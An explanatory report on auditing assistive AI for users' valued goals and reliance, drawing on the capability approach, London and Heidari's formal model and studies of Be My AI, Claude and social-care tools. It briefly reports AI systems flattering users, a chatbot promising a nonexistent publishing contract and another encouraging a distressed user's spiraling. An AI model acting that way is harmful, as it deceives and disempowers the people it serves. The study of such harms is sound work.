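# How to measure whether assistive AI serves the goals its users value, and how far they rely on it

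## Assistance, valued goals and reliance: the basic ideas

Assistive AI is AI that helps people do things they want or need to do but would find difficult or impossible without it. Its users need not be disabled. A blind man who photographs a letter so that an app can read it aloud uses assistive AI, and so does a sighted manager who has a chatbot draft her email.

Developers, and the employers, councils and charities that deploy their systems, tend to have plenty of data on use, such as how many people open the app, how often they come back and how many press the thumbs-up button. A deployer can tell from these figures that people use the system and, on the whole, like it, but not whether it helps them with anything they care about or what happens to them when it gives a wrong answer or goes offline.

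Users can even give higher approval to conversations that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that users come away with false beliefs or value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. People who rate chats may not be typical users, and transcripts usually show only a risk of harm, not whether harm occurred. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may simply like to defer. Still, a developer who looked only at approval rates would have missed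 the problem.

Dissatisfaction can mislead too, because a device that hurts its user may still serve his goals. Austin and Holloway (2022), in *Assistive Technology (AT), for What?*, quote a man whose prosthesis dates from 2007 and hurts him. It would do badly on a comfort survey, but he said he could still go to many places with it and could not run his business without it.

### Three kinds of assistive AI

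Be My AI, part of the phone app Be My Eyes, describes photos that blind users take and answers their questions about them. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 11 blind adults to use it in daily life for ten days and to note what they were trying to do each time. This produced 363 diary interactions, and the researchers counted one as a success if the user said it had met their goal. Most (286) were short successes, with a median of two conversational rounds. Another 53 were failures, many of which the user gave up on early, often because the camera had missed the part that mattered. The remaining 24 were long struggles with mixed outcomes and a median of 10.5 rounds, so they would look like the most engaged sessions if engagement were measured by counting messages. In one of them, a woman needed ten rounds to find the ranch dressing in her refrigerator.

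General chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are not designed for a particular group of users, but disabled people use them as aids. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind users describe relying on such tools extensively, including to fix computer problems. The answers often referred to things on the screen that the users could not see, which risked leaving them stuck halfway through a task. Telling the assistant that the user is blind does not always solve this. A participant in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) told ChatGPT that he was blind, in an unfamiliar room and looking for an umbrella, but the description he got was no more useful than before.

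In care and support services, the person who operates the AI is often not the person whose life it is supposed to improve. The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports a pilot in Swindon in which social workers used an AI tool for their paperwork. Administrative time fell by 63%. Writing up an assessment took 1.5 hours instead of 4, and the assessment conversation took 30 minutes instead of 90. These figures all measure staff time. The council uses the conversation to find out what support an adult needs and what that adult wants from daily life. Shortening it by an hour might be a relief to everyone or might leave important things unsaid, and the figures don't show which. AI is also used more directly in care, for example in sensors that listen for falls at night and software that drafts care plans. The Department's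 *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) warns that evidence for truly personalised AI care plans is limited, and tells providers to have a member of staff review each plan.

The World Health Organization (WHO) supplies the standard definition of assistive technology, a field older and wider than assistive AI. WHO's fact sheet *Assistive technology* (2024) defines an assistive product as any external product whose primary purpose is to "maintain or improve an individual's functioning and independence" and thereby improve that person's well-being. Assistive technology is the application of knowledge and skills related to such products, including the systems and services around them. The definition covers software and cognitive aids, and the fact sheet lists time management software alongside wheelchairs and hearing aids. It gives the number of people who need at least one assistive product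 as more than 2.5 billion.

The words "primary purpose" in WHO's definition exclude a general chatbot, even one that a blind person uses all day, which makes the definition awkward for an audit. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) point out that firms draw on the idea of assistance whenever they sell a "virtual assistant", implying that the product will help people overcome some common human limitation. Their formal model of assistance holds such products to that promise by requiring an assistive system to enable people to better advance the plans and projects that matter to them.

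### Requests, preferences and valued goals

Three things that are easy to run together:

- A *request* is what the person literally types, says or presses.
- A *preference* is what they like or would pick at that moment, such as a shorter answer.
- A *valued goal* is something they want to do or be after informed reflection.

A blind participant in the Be My AI study was trying to find her keys in an unfamiliar room. Her request was only a photo, because the app doesn't accept a question with the first picture. She preferred less talk, and complained that the app gave her "a bunch of information that I did not want". Her immediate goal was to find the keys, and her broader goal was presumably to be able to manage in a strange room without calling someone over. The photo conveyed neither her preference nor these goals.

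In her case the preference and the goal were at least compatible, but the two can conflict. Sharma and colleagues found users who had asked Claude to write personal messages for them, sent the messages, and later regretted it, some saying "it wasn't me". These users got what they asked for and liked it enough to send it, but it turned out that they wanted to speak in their own voice.

In the phrase "informed reflection", *informed* means that the person knows roughly what the AI gets wrong and what other help they could have, and *reflection* means that they would still stand by the goal once the moment had passed. The danger is that an auditor will use this definition to overrule people ("you don't really want that"). London and Heidari count unjustified paternalism among the ways that attempts to assist go wrong, and Sharma and colleagues insist that each person must discover their values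 for themselves. So a valued goal has to come from the person. *Goal elicitation* is any procedure for finding out what that goal is, whether by asking, observing or inferring. A good procedure gives people the information and the time to reflect without supplying the answer.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. It is an attitude, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's output or letting it do part of a task. Reliance in this sense is neither good nor bad.

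Trust and reliance often occur together, but not always. An office worker with ten minutes to a deadline may send an AI draft that she has doubts about. A blind man may trust an app to read his letters but still ask his wife to read one because she is sitting next to him. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people rely on a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They note that a person may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and conclude that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. An auditor therefore has to look at what people did to learn about their reliance.

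*Over-reliance* is relying on the AI when that makes the outcome worse, judged by the user's own goals. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or not using help that would have made the outcome better. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting the AI's help when it is right and declining it when it is wrong.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
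| The person declines | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The Be My AI diaries record participants both rejecting and accepting wrong answers. One participant asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad and heard "February 2024". She knew it could not be that old and ignored the answer, which is appropriate reliance. A few others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which is over-reliance. If the woman with the salad had later disbelieved a correct date for her yogurt and thrown the yogurt away, that would have been under-reliance.

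Under these definitions, even a careful person can over-rely on an assistant. The woman with the salad could check the answer against her rough idea of when she had bought it, but a blind person using an unfamiliar microwave has no such check. This is also a problem for measuring success by asking users, because a misreading that nobody notices can be counted as a success.

A good result does not prove that reliance was appropriate. If an AI gives 100 answers, 95 of them right, and the user accepts all 100, she ends up with 95 correct answers but has caught none of the five errors. Raees and Papangelis would say that she is merely complying. Researchers have proposed several formulas to separate compliance from judgement but have not settled on one. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used novices, so this literature has little evidence about people who have used the same aid for years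 and know how it tends to behave.

The table also applies only when there is a right answer, as there is for a washing machine. There may not be one for a letter to an estranged brother, which is why the definition of over-reliance mentions the user's own goals. The messages that Claude's users came to regret may have contained no false statements. Ibrahim and colleagues cover such cases by counting undesirable delegation as over-reliance, along with accepting wrong output. They add that undesirable delegation is harder to detect.

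### Dependence and erosion

Over-reliance happens on a particular occasion, while *dependence* is a state in which the person does worse, or feels unable to cope, when the AI is taken away. Either can occur without the other. The people who misread their microwaves may have used the app only twice, and someone may depend completely on an aid that has never misled them.

Dependence is not in itself a fault. One person told Austin and Holloway that without assistive technology they could not collect their daughter and would have to rely on someone else to do business. This person depends heavily on the technology, and it is doing what it should. But the more a person would lose if a system failed, the more it matters how often it fails and who is there to help when it does.

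*Erosion* is the part of dependence that comes from losing an ability the person had before using the AI. Someone who could never walk unaided loses no ability by using a wheelchair, but someone who did sums in their head until they owned a calculator, and now cannot, has lost one. Much erosion is harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which people can safely forget once they have GPS. They worry only about the loss of skills people need to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Ibrahim and colleagues are more worried about language models. They argue that a calculator is almost always right and replaces one narrow skill, whereas a language model makes mistakes and may weaken writing, reasoning and judgement together. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but they could still weaken several skills at once.

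### Augmenting and replacing

To *augment* is to add AI to the support a person already has, and to *replace* is to withdraw a human or other service because AI is expected to do its work. The same type of software can do either. In the Swindon pilot, social workers got a tool that helped with their paperwork, and the government says the result was more time for care. Worcestershire County Council also plans to give its social workers a transcription tool, Beam Notes, which turns meetings into structured reports and might free 20% to 30% of their time. But *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the council, which faces a £98 million budget gap next year, is also consulting on removing the equivalent of 22 full-time roles in children's and adult social care and using AI for the administrative work.

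The deputy leader calls the plan a way of transforming services and denies that it is about removing staff, while the union Unison calls the roles "critical to safeguarding". They disagree about what the 22 people's work involves. The software may cover that work if they only type, but a transcript of a meeting will not replace them if they also notice when a child has gone quiet. Beam Notes augments the work of a social worker who keeps her job, even if a family loses a familiar contact to it. A system meant to replace a service has to meet a higher standard than one that adds to it, because people still have the old support when an added tool fails.

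### An invented example: Mara

Mara is a hypothetical office worker who has had memory difficulties since a brain injury. She uses an AI assistant that summarises her email, drafts replies, keeps her calendar, reminds her of things and takes notes in meetings. It can also suggest what she might say in meetings. A support worker goes over the week with her too. Mara has three goals: to keep up with her work email, to run her own week, and to speak for herself in meetings.

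The assistant could help Mara with all three goals, or only seem to. If it drafts a reply and she checks and sends it, she is keeping up with her email. If it fills her calendar and she follows the reminders, her week will be orderly, but it is doubtful that she is the one running it. On a bad morning, she might give a thumbs-up to a script to read out in a meeting, even if using it defeats the third goal. Her injury also makes errors hard to catch. If the assistant's notes record that she agreed to a Friday deadline, she may not remember the meeting well enough to check them, much as the blind person at the microwave cannot check the assistant's answer. Her support worker might ask whether Friday is realistic. If her employer stopped paying for the support worker because the assistant now handles the calendar, the same software would have gone from augmenting her support to replacing part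 of it.

Anyone who audits Mara's assistant has four questions to answer:

1. Which goals does she value?
2. How much progress is she making on each of them?
3. How much does she rely on the AI, is that reliance appropriate, and how would she manage without it?
4. Which of her goals does the AI leave wholly or partly unmet (each of these is a *gap*), and who, if anyone, meets them?

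## A formal test of whether an AI system assists someone

The capability approach judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, rather than by what they own. The economist Amartya Sen started it with a 1980 lecture, *Equality of What?*, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it further. *Functionings* are the things a person actually does and is, such as reading the post or being well nourished. *Capabilities* are the functionings a person could achieve if they chose to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* explains, whether someone can turn a resource into a functioning depends on personal, social and environmental conditions, called *conversion factors*. Two blind people may own the same phone with the same reading app, but the app does little for the one without internet at home.

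People who live the same way may have had very different choices. Someone who fasts and someone who has no food both go hungry, but only the first could eat, so *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) calls it misleading to measure quality of life by functionings alone. A usage log has the same weakness. It can show that Mara read out a script in Tuesday's meeting, but not whether she could have spoken without one.

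In *Assistive Technology (AT), for What?*, Austin and Holloway apply the approach to devices. They argue that a device is only a means to the things its users value, so it should be judged by them. They interviewed ten international experts and five people in Freetown, Sierra Leone. One expert criticised exoskeletons, robotic suits that let wheelchair users walk, asking what was so important about "walking very slowly and uncomfortably". An exoskeleton would pass a test of walking, but a wheelchair may be better at getting its user to work. In Freetown, one interviewee valued assistive technology for getting disabled people into meetings where the committee would recognise them. Another expert warned that stigma can still exclude people from the discussion after the technology has got them into the room.

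Fifteen interviews are too few to show how many users think like this, but a much larger set of answers suggests the same. *Understanding the Impact of Assistive Technology on Users’ Lives in England* (2025) analyses 6,403 written replies about what assistive products do for the people who use them. QUEST 2.0, the most widely used questionnaire in the field, covers matters such as a device's size, weight and repairs, while the replies also mention knitting, painting and singing in a choir.

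### From resources to the best available lives

Austin and Holloway supply a standard but no procedure for checking whether a particular system meets it. London and Heidari come closer, with a formal model of one person's options at one moment. For Mara, its ingredients are:

- **x**, her resources: the assistant, her money, the support worker's hours, and information such as how to use the assistant. X is the set of all the bundles of resources within her reach.
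- **c**, her personal characteristics, including her memory and her ability to read English.
- **s**, the conditions of the society she lives in, such as whether colleagues wait while she finds her words.
- **f**, a pattern of use, such as checking each draft before she sends it. F is the set of all the patterns she could follow.
- **b**, the functionings that result.

The model combines them in one equation:

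b = f(x; s, c)

If Mara sends drafts unread instead of checking them, f changes and so does b, although she has the same software. She can choose x and f, but at the moment of choice she is stuck with c and s. Her freedom, Q, is the set of every combination of functionings she could reach:

Q = {b : b = f(x; s, c) for some f in F and some x in X}

The model uses two functions to rank these combinations. The function v scores each one against Mara's valued goals, giving each goal a separate score. The function u represents her other preferences, such as wanting a script on a bad morning. Choosing by u is harmless when the choice is trivial, but London and Heidari call it a breakdown in agency when the choice is momentous and u conflicts with v. The model assumes v is known, so an auditor has to find it through some form of goal elicitation.

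One combination *dominates* another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. The best lives available to Mara are those that nothing else in Q dominates:

M(Q, v) = {b in Q : no b′ in Q has v(b′) ≻ v(b)}

Here ≻ means "dominates", and ⪰ means "is at least as good on every goal". Suppose Mara rates a typical week out of ten for keeping up with email, running her own week and speaking for herself. The week rates (5, 5, 3) if she puts email first and (3, 5, 6) if she spends that time preparing for meetings instead. Neither option dominates the other, so both are in M. A week in which she does neither, rated (3, 5, 3), would be in Q but not in M. The ratings are a simplification, and London and Heidari warn against reducing a life plan to a couple of numbers.

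### Two conditions for a permissible interaction

An *interaction* is anything another person or an AI system does that changes X, c or s. The model therefore covers people who never use the software, such as an older woman whose children install a monitoring device in her home. It would also cover a decision by Mara's employer to stop paying for her support worker.

The first condition protects a minimum that everyone has a right to. London and Heidari take it from Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which includes bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and control over one's environment. A function r rates each combination of functionings on these capabilities, and θ is the lowest acceptable level of each. The level can vary with c, because some people have disabilities so profound that certain levels are out of reach. Q∗ is the part of Q that meets all the minimums. For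 someone who starts with such options, the condition is:

Q∗′ ≠ ∅

The prime marks the situation after the interaction. In words, the person must still have at least one way to live at or above every minimum. This is a weak requirement, since Q∗ could shrink from a thousand options to one and still satisfy it. The second condition asks for more:

For every b in M(Q, v), there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ⪰ v(b).

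For each of the best lives Mara could have led before, she must still be able to lead one at least as good for every goal. Options she had no considered reason to want may disappear.

### Weak and meaningful benefit

An interaction is *weakly beneficial* if it improves Q as judged by u:

For every b in Q, there is a b′ in Q′ with u(b′) ⪰ u(b), and for at least one b in Q, there is a b′ in Q′ with u(b′) ≻ u(b).

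Almost any product can do this for someone. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that plays music without the user having to reach for a phone. They keep the word *assistance* for meaningful benefit, which takes two forms. An interaction can raise basic capabilities, in which case the same formula applies with Q∗ in place of Q and r in place of u. The largest benefits of this kind lift someone over a threshold. If Mara's injury made her forget meals and medicines, reminders that kept her healthy would qualify. An interaction can also advance her life plans:

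For every b in M(Q, v), there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ⪰ v(b), and for at least one b in M(Q, v), there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≻ v(b).

The table shows how three possible features would change Mara's best available weeks. The scores are for email, running her own week and speaking for herself, in that order.

| Feature | Best weeks available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5, 3) or (3, 5, 6) | Starting point |
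| Turning on the radio by voice | (5, 5, 3) or (3, 5, 6) | Weak benefit |
| Email summaries that she can check | (7, 5, 3) or (5, 5, 6) | Assistance |
| Answering email and replacing her in meetings | (9, 5, 1) | Breaks the second condition |

The radio command pleases her but doesn't change how well she can achieve her goals. The summaries save her time, so she can do better at email however she spends the week. The last feature answers her email and sends written statements to meetings, and her colleagues then stop inviting her. Her email score is now higher than ever, and her total is 15, up from at most 14. But no way of spending the week gives her even a 3 for speaking for herself, so the interaction is impermissible.

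If she could switch that feature off and her colleagues kept inviting her, she would still have her old weeks as well as the new one, so the second condition would hold. It is less clear whether this counts as assistance. Under the formula it does not, because (9, 5, 1) dominates neither of the old weeks. But London and Heidari's explanation in words seems to allow any new way of pursuing her plan that removes no others.

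The formulas for weak benefit and for raising basic capabilities also have a loophole. The second half of each requires only that some option in the new set be better than some option in the old one. If Mara already has a good option and a bad one, a feature that changes nothing passes, because the good option in the new set is better than the bad one in the old set. London and Heidari's wording shows that they intend a real improvement. The life-plan formula doesn't have this loophole, because nothing in the old Q can dominate a member of M, so the better option has to be new.

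### Reliance raises the stakes

London and Heidari argue that relying on an AI system can create a high-stakes situation, even outside the places people usually associate with high-stakes AI, such as hospitals and disaster zones. When someone counts on a system for something critical to their basic capabilities or life goals, every fault in it becomes a threat to them. Mara might at first use her reminders as a convenience alongside a paper diary. Once she gives up the diary, a missed reminder can make her miss an appointment, even though the software is the same.

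In the 2023 assessment behind *Understanding the Impact of Assistive Technology on Users' Lives in England*, 83% of disabled people called their assistive products very important at all times, and one respondent was "totally reliant" on hearing aids. These answers concern assistive products in general, and they show how much people would lose if the products failed, but not how often that happens. Still, a developer who rates a system's risk only once, at launch, will underestimate the risk to its most committed users.

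### When an assistant may overrule its user

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. London and Heidari, drawing mostly on the philosopher Alan Goldman, consider it justified only if four conditions hold together:

1. The one who intervenes knows what the person would choose if they were well informed and thinking clearly, given v.
2. The person is unaware of a fact that would change their choice.
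3. There is no way to tell them in the circumstances.
4. The burden of intervening does not outweigh the risk it averts.

In Goldman's example, a man who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train, and his friend drags him off. The friend has no time to explain and does little harm. Stopping the train would violate the fourth condition.

An AI assistant will seldom meet the third condition, because software that can block a message can usually show a warning instead. If Mara is about to accept a deadline that clashes with a hospital appointment, the assistant should tell her about the clash and let her decide. The first condition is also hard to meet. London and Heidari expect estimates of a person's values to be wrong often, and they deny that developers should set out to build paternalistic systems.

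They are more comfortable with limits that people set for themselves, such as software that stops them from sending texts when drunk. Mara could ask her assistant to hold anything she writes after six in the evening until the next morning. If her support worker turned on the same setting without asking, that would be unjustified paternalism, because the support worker could have talked to her instead.

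### Where the model falls short

The model holds v fixed. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that accounts of assistance assume the person has already formed a life plan, when AI can help form it. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot praised his poems for months and then promised him a nonexistent publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. The chatbot had shaped the ambition it claimed to serve. London and Heidari partly answer this objection, because their first condition rests on everyone's interest in being able to form and revise a life plan. But that condition protects only a minimum and does not detect a gradual shift in what someone wants.

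This affects when an auditor should ask about goals. If a year of using fluent scripts leads Mara to believe that she never cared about speaking for herself, an auditor who first asks about her goals at the end of the year will find no loss. Asking her before she gets the assistant would reveal the change, though not whether she changed her mind freely. But people who have long been shut out may name goals that are too modest even at the start. One of Austin and Holloway's experts spoke of a "habit of exclusion", in which such people come to believe that nothing can be done about their exclusion.

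The model also covers a single moment and treats c as constant, although London and Heidari acknowledge that practice builds skills and ageing can reduce them. Erosion is a fall in c, so a test on the day of installation cannot detect it. Q also doesn't measure how secure an option is. *A Social Justice Approach to Assistive Technology and Well-Being* (Rivas Velarde, 2026) reports interviews with 19 blind and visually impaired adults in Cali, Colombia. One could use the bank only with someone trusted, because the cash machines were inaccessible and unsafe. The study uses the term "insecure functioning" for something a person achieves under threat of losing it. Mara's email would be insecure in this sense if it depended on a free trial.

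Finally, the model often cannot rank two outcomes, such as (7, 5, 3) and (5, 5, 6). *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) avoids this by giving each person's set of capabilities a single value, that of the best result they can reach with it. This makes any two situations comparable, but someone must first decide how much email is worth relative to speech. If the auditor added up Mara's scores, the feature that shut her out of meetings would count as an improvement. London and Heidari reject a single scale for this sort of reason, and it seems right to let Mara choose between two good weeks.

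Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to do without v. They object that London and Heidari's approach requires a deep understanding of meaning and a hard-to-compile list of capabilities. Their alternative, designed as an objective for AI systems to pursue, starts with the probability that a person attains each possible goal. They discount each probability for delay, raise it to a power (they suggest squaring it), and take the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The measure can be calculated without knowing what anyone wants, but it counts every goal equally. If Mara lost the ability to speak for herself and gained the ability to start the radio by voice, she would still have 3 bits.

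### Using the model in an audit

London and Heidari offer their model as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists. They do not intend it for automated compliance checking, which they expect would raise serious ethical and technical problems. An auditor can still follow the model's order of questions, asking first whether the system pushes anyone below a basic minimum, then whether it closes off anything they value, and only then whether it advances a goal. To answer these questions, the auditor needs to find out what people could do as well as log what they did, and score each goal separately.

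In *A Participatory Strategy for AI Ethics in Education and Rehabilitation*, Cesaroni, Pasqua and colleagues (2025) turn the capability approach into practical questions about ARTIS, an AI reading aid for children who struggle to understand text. One is which capabilities the aid promotes and which it constrains. They put the questions to six engineers and six clinicians, who raised useful points about how much control clinicians should keep. In the model's terms, though, these experts could tell us much more about c and s than about v, which has to come from the children.

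## Finding out which goals users value

An auditor who uses London and Heidari's model must first find out v, the person's valued goals. The auditor can interview each person, but this is slow. It is faster to have a language model conduct the interviews, have the assistant ask questions as people use it, or infer goals from usage logs, but these methods are more likely to mistake a passing preference for a valued goal.

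### Structured interviews

Occupational therapists help people with illnesses or disabilities manage everyday activities. To find out which activities matter to a person, they can use a standard interview called the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure (COPM), which covers self-care, work or study, and leisure. The person names activities they want or need to do but are not managing well, and rates the importance of each from 1 to 10. They then choose up to five of these and rate, also from 1 to 10, how well they do each one now (performance) and how satisfied they are with that (satisfaction).

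Suppose a therapist interviews Mara before she gets her assistant, at a time when she has been putting email first:

| Goal | Importance | Performance | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up with work email | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Run her own week | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Speak for herself in meetings | 10 | 3 | 2 |

Mara gives email and running her week the same performance score, but she is much less satisfied with how her week runs. She is often behind on email, but so are her colleagues. Her week goes fairly smoothly, mainly because her support worker plans it. A developer who asked only which task took up most of her time would probably have built an email tool, even though email is the goal she cares about least. The therapist can also repeat the ratings later to measure change.

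The COPM does not require fluent speech. *BCI move* (Hammond, Rowley and colleagues, 2025) used it with nine severely disabled children and teenagers who were learning to drive a powered wheelchair or platform with a brain-computer interface. A headset recorded each child's brain activity while they imagined an action, such as kicking a ball, and software turned the signal into a driving command. To join, a child had to be able to answer yes or no reliably, by any method. The children and their caregivers then worked out goals with a therapist and rated those goals.

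Because the trial tested powered mobility, all of those goals had to concern it. An audit should start by asking about the user's goals in general, not just those related to the tool. If the therapist had asked Mara what she wanted from an email assistant, she would have had no reason to mention meetings.

The COPM interview also focuses on problems, so it can miss goals that a user already meets, and this matters more for AI than for wheelchairs. If Mara had been speaking confidently in meetings all along, she would not have named that as a problem, and the auditor would have no record of a goal that ready-made scripts could later undermine. An auditor can fix this by also asking what she does well now and would hate to hand over. The interview's dependence on memory is harder to fix. Mara may not recall how last month's meetings went, so it would help to have her calendar open while she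 gives her ratings.

Other methods match people to a device before they receive it. In *Assessment and counseling to get the best efficiency and effectiveness*, Pousada García, Groba Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) planned to use one called Matching Person and Technology. Their Spanish trial would test a robot that helps disabled people aged 2 to 21 with daily activities. On a first worksheet, the person considers areas of life such as remembering, communication and employment, and records their strengths and goals in any area where they have difficulty. On a second form, they rate their satisfaction with 12 aspects of life, including autonomy and belonging, and choose the ones they most want to improve. Two months after they first use the device, another form measures how well it suits them in different situations.

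Doing this early matters because people often abandon devices that don't suit them, after someone has already paid for them. Pousada García and colleagues published a plan, not results, so their paper doesn't show that the forms prevent this. But the same order suits an audit of AI, where deployers tend to buy the software first and only later, if ever, ask people what they wanted from it.

Users given a checklist will report only the goals that its headings bring to mind. In interviews lasting 60 to 105 minutes, Rivas Velarde's study asked blind and visually impaired adults in Colombia about their life stories and their ideas of a good life. The researchers sorted the answers under Nussbaum's ten capabilities, then looked for themes they had not expected from the list, such as the wish to look attractive. One participant, who admitted to being vain, talked about buying more clothes and dyeing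 their hair. The heading "self-care" on a worksheet might prompt someone to mention this wish, or it might make them think of washing. A developer who never heard about the wish would be unlikely to think of an app that tells a blind person whether an outfit looks good.

### Interviews run by a language model

Interviews of that length are expensive, so a company with millions of users can interview only a tiny number of them. Anthropic built a version of Claude, called Anthropic Interviewer, to conduct interviews. According to Anthropic, researchers first set the aims of a study, and Claude drafts an interview guide for them to revise. Claude then interviews each participant, choosing follow-up questions based on their answers. Finally, it helps the researchers find themes and quotations in the transcripts.

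Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports the largest use of the tool. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part, and 80,508 people did, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. One participant published their conversation in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508* (2026). Claude told them the interview would take 10 to 15 minutes, then asked what they had last used a chatbot for and what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. After several follow-ups about why that mattered, Claude asked about a time when AI had come close to this vision, about ways of developing AI that would go against it, and whether they had anything to add.

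Claude then sorted the transcripts. It gave each person one main wish but any number of concerns. These were the most common:

| Main wish | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better, more meaningful work | 19% | AI is unreliable | 27% |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 14% | Jobs and the economy | 22% |
| Help managing daily life | 14% | Loss of human autonomy | 22% |
| More free time | 11% | Losing the ability to think | 16% |
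| Financial independence | 10% | Lack of regulation and accountability | 15% |

Many people who have trouble with planning and organisation said they used AI to support their memory and help them follow through on tasks, so they would belong in the third row with Mara.

Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what that would make possible, they talked about life outside work. Anthropic reports that a wish to automate email turned out to be a wish for more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

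The interviews moved from people's requests to the goals behind them, which is what an auditor wants and a satisfaction survey would have missed. But people asked why they want faster email can hardly answer "faster email". Some may have discovered a goal during the interview, while others may have reached for a respectable answer, and an auditor can't tell which happened from the transcripts alone. It would help to find out later what people did with the time they saved. A freelance software engineer in France said that the ratio of work to rest "hasn't changed at all" and that you just have to run faster.

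Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) acknowledges that its sample includes only people with personal Claude.ai accounts who chose to respond. That leaves out people who have never used AI, people who tried Claude and gave up, and people who use it only through an employer's account. About 23,000 participants were in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. When the interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision, 81% said yes, but the people most likely to say no had probably stopped using it. The interviewer also didn't ask directly about details such as occupation, so Claude inferred them from passing remarks.

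Even a perfect sample would not let a deployer infer Mara's goals from these percentages. The study does offer a good list of things to ask about and a format that a deployer could use with its own users. The blog post shows why the format needs a final open question. It was only when Claude asked whether there was anything else that the participant described talking to a chatbot while ill and stressed, being encouraged to keep "spiraling", and spending several days in a bad state.

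### Questions the assistant asks during use

An assistant can also ask people what they want at the moment they want it. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a small language model to build a profile of the user by asking a series of questions. The trained model's questions drew out more about the user than the untrained model's. However, the users were simulated and answered from a written profile. Real people often have to work out what they want while they answer, and may answer differently a week later.

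*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested clarifying questions on 180 people. Each participant made three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip, with fixed requirements. In one scenario, they needed a smart lock installed within a week. Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves or have someone do it, and got a recommendation that followed their answers. For every participant, one of the three recommendations was sound and the other two each broke one requirement. For example, the recommended lock might suit someone who wanted to install it themselves but take two weeks to arrive.

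| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They accepted more sound recommendations, which is partly desirable, because their recommendations matched their preferences while the other group's were picked at random. But they also accepted more flawed recommendations, and that increase was almost as large. They were more likely to accept a flaw in a part of the plan they had been asked about (60%) than one elsewhere (43%). Zheng and colleagues tested the questions and the tailored answers together, so it is unclear which of the two made people less careful.

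In Mara's case, the assistant might ask whether she wants a warm or formal reply, then write a warm one that agrees to a deadline she has already said she can't meet. She may be less inclined to check the reply because she has just told the assistant what she wanted. An assistant that asks questions should therefore repeat the user's fixed requirements next to its answer. Asking people about their preferences can also change how they rely on the system, so an auditor should not introduce the questions halfway through a measurement of reliance.

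People don't always welcome questions, either. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) reports a study in which Americans saw a user's message with three possible responses: a direct answer, a routine follow-up question, and a question meant to explore the topic. They most often preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, although the exploratory questions did more to make them want to keep thinking. They were most open to questions when the message asked for advice, described a dilemma or concerned creative work or research. This suggests that an assistant should ask about users' goals only when the task involves one. For example, it could reasonably ask Mara "Would you like to write this one yourself?" before she messages her manager about her workload, but she would find the same question tiresome before a reply about the car park.

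### Inferring goals from behaviour

Usage logs are easy to collect and don't interrupt anyone, but they don't reliably show what people value. They record what people choose, which economists call their *revealed preferences*, rather than what they say they want, their *stated preferences*. People may click on something because it takes the least effort or appears first on the screen. They may come back out of habit, because the first attempt failed, or because they have no alternative. Ratings reflect how an answer felt at the time, and Sharma and colleagues found that they can be higher for conversations that may harm people. Logs are also limited to what the product offers. If Mara's assistant can't help her practise what she wants to say, her wish to practise won't appear in them.

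Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured how far people's ratings of AI responses diverge from what they say they care about. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that other participants thought strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on the text features a developer would use software to measure as a proxy for that quality.

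More specific requests predicted people's ratings better. Length counted for less in the ratings of people who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, and for more among those who had asked for longer ones. This is a reason for auditors to collect complaints about particular answers as well as general statements of principle.

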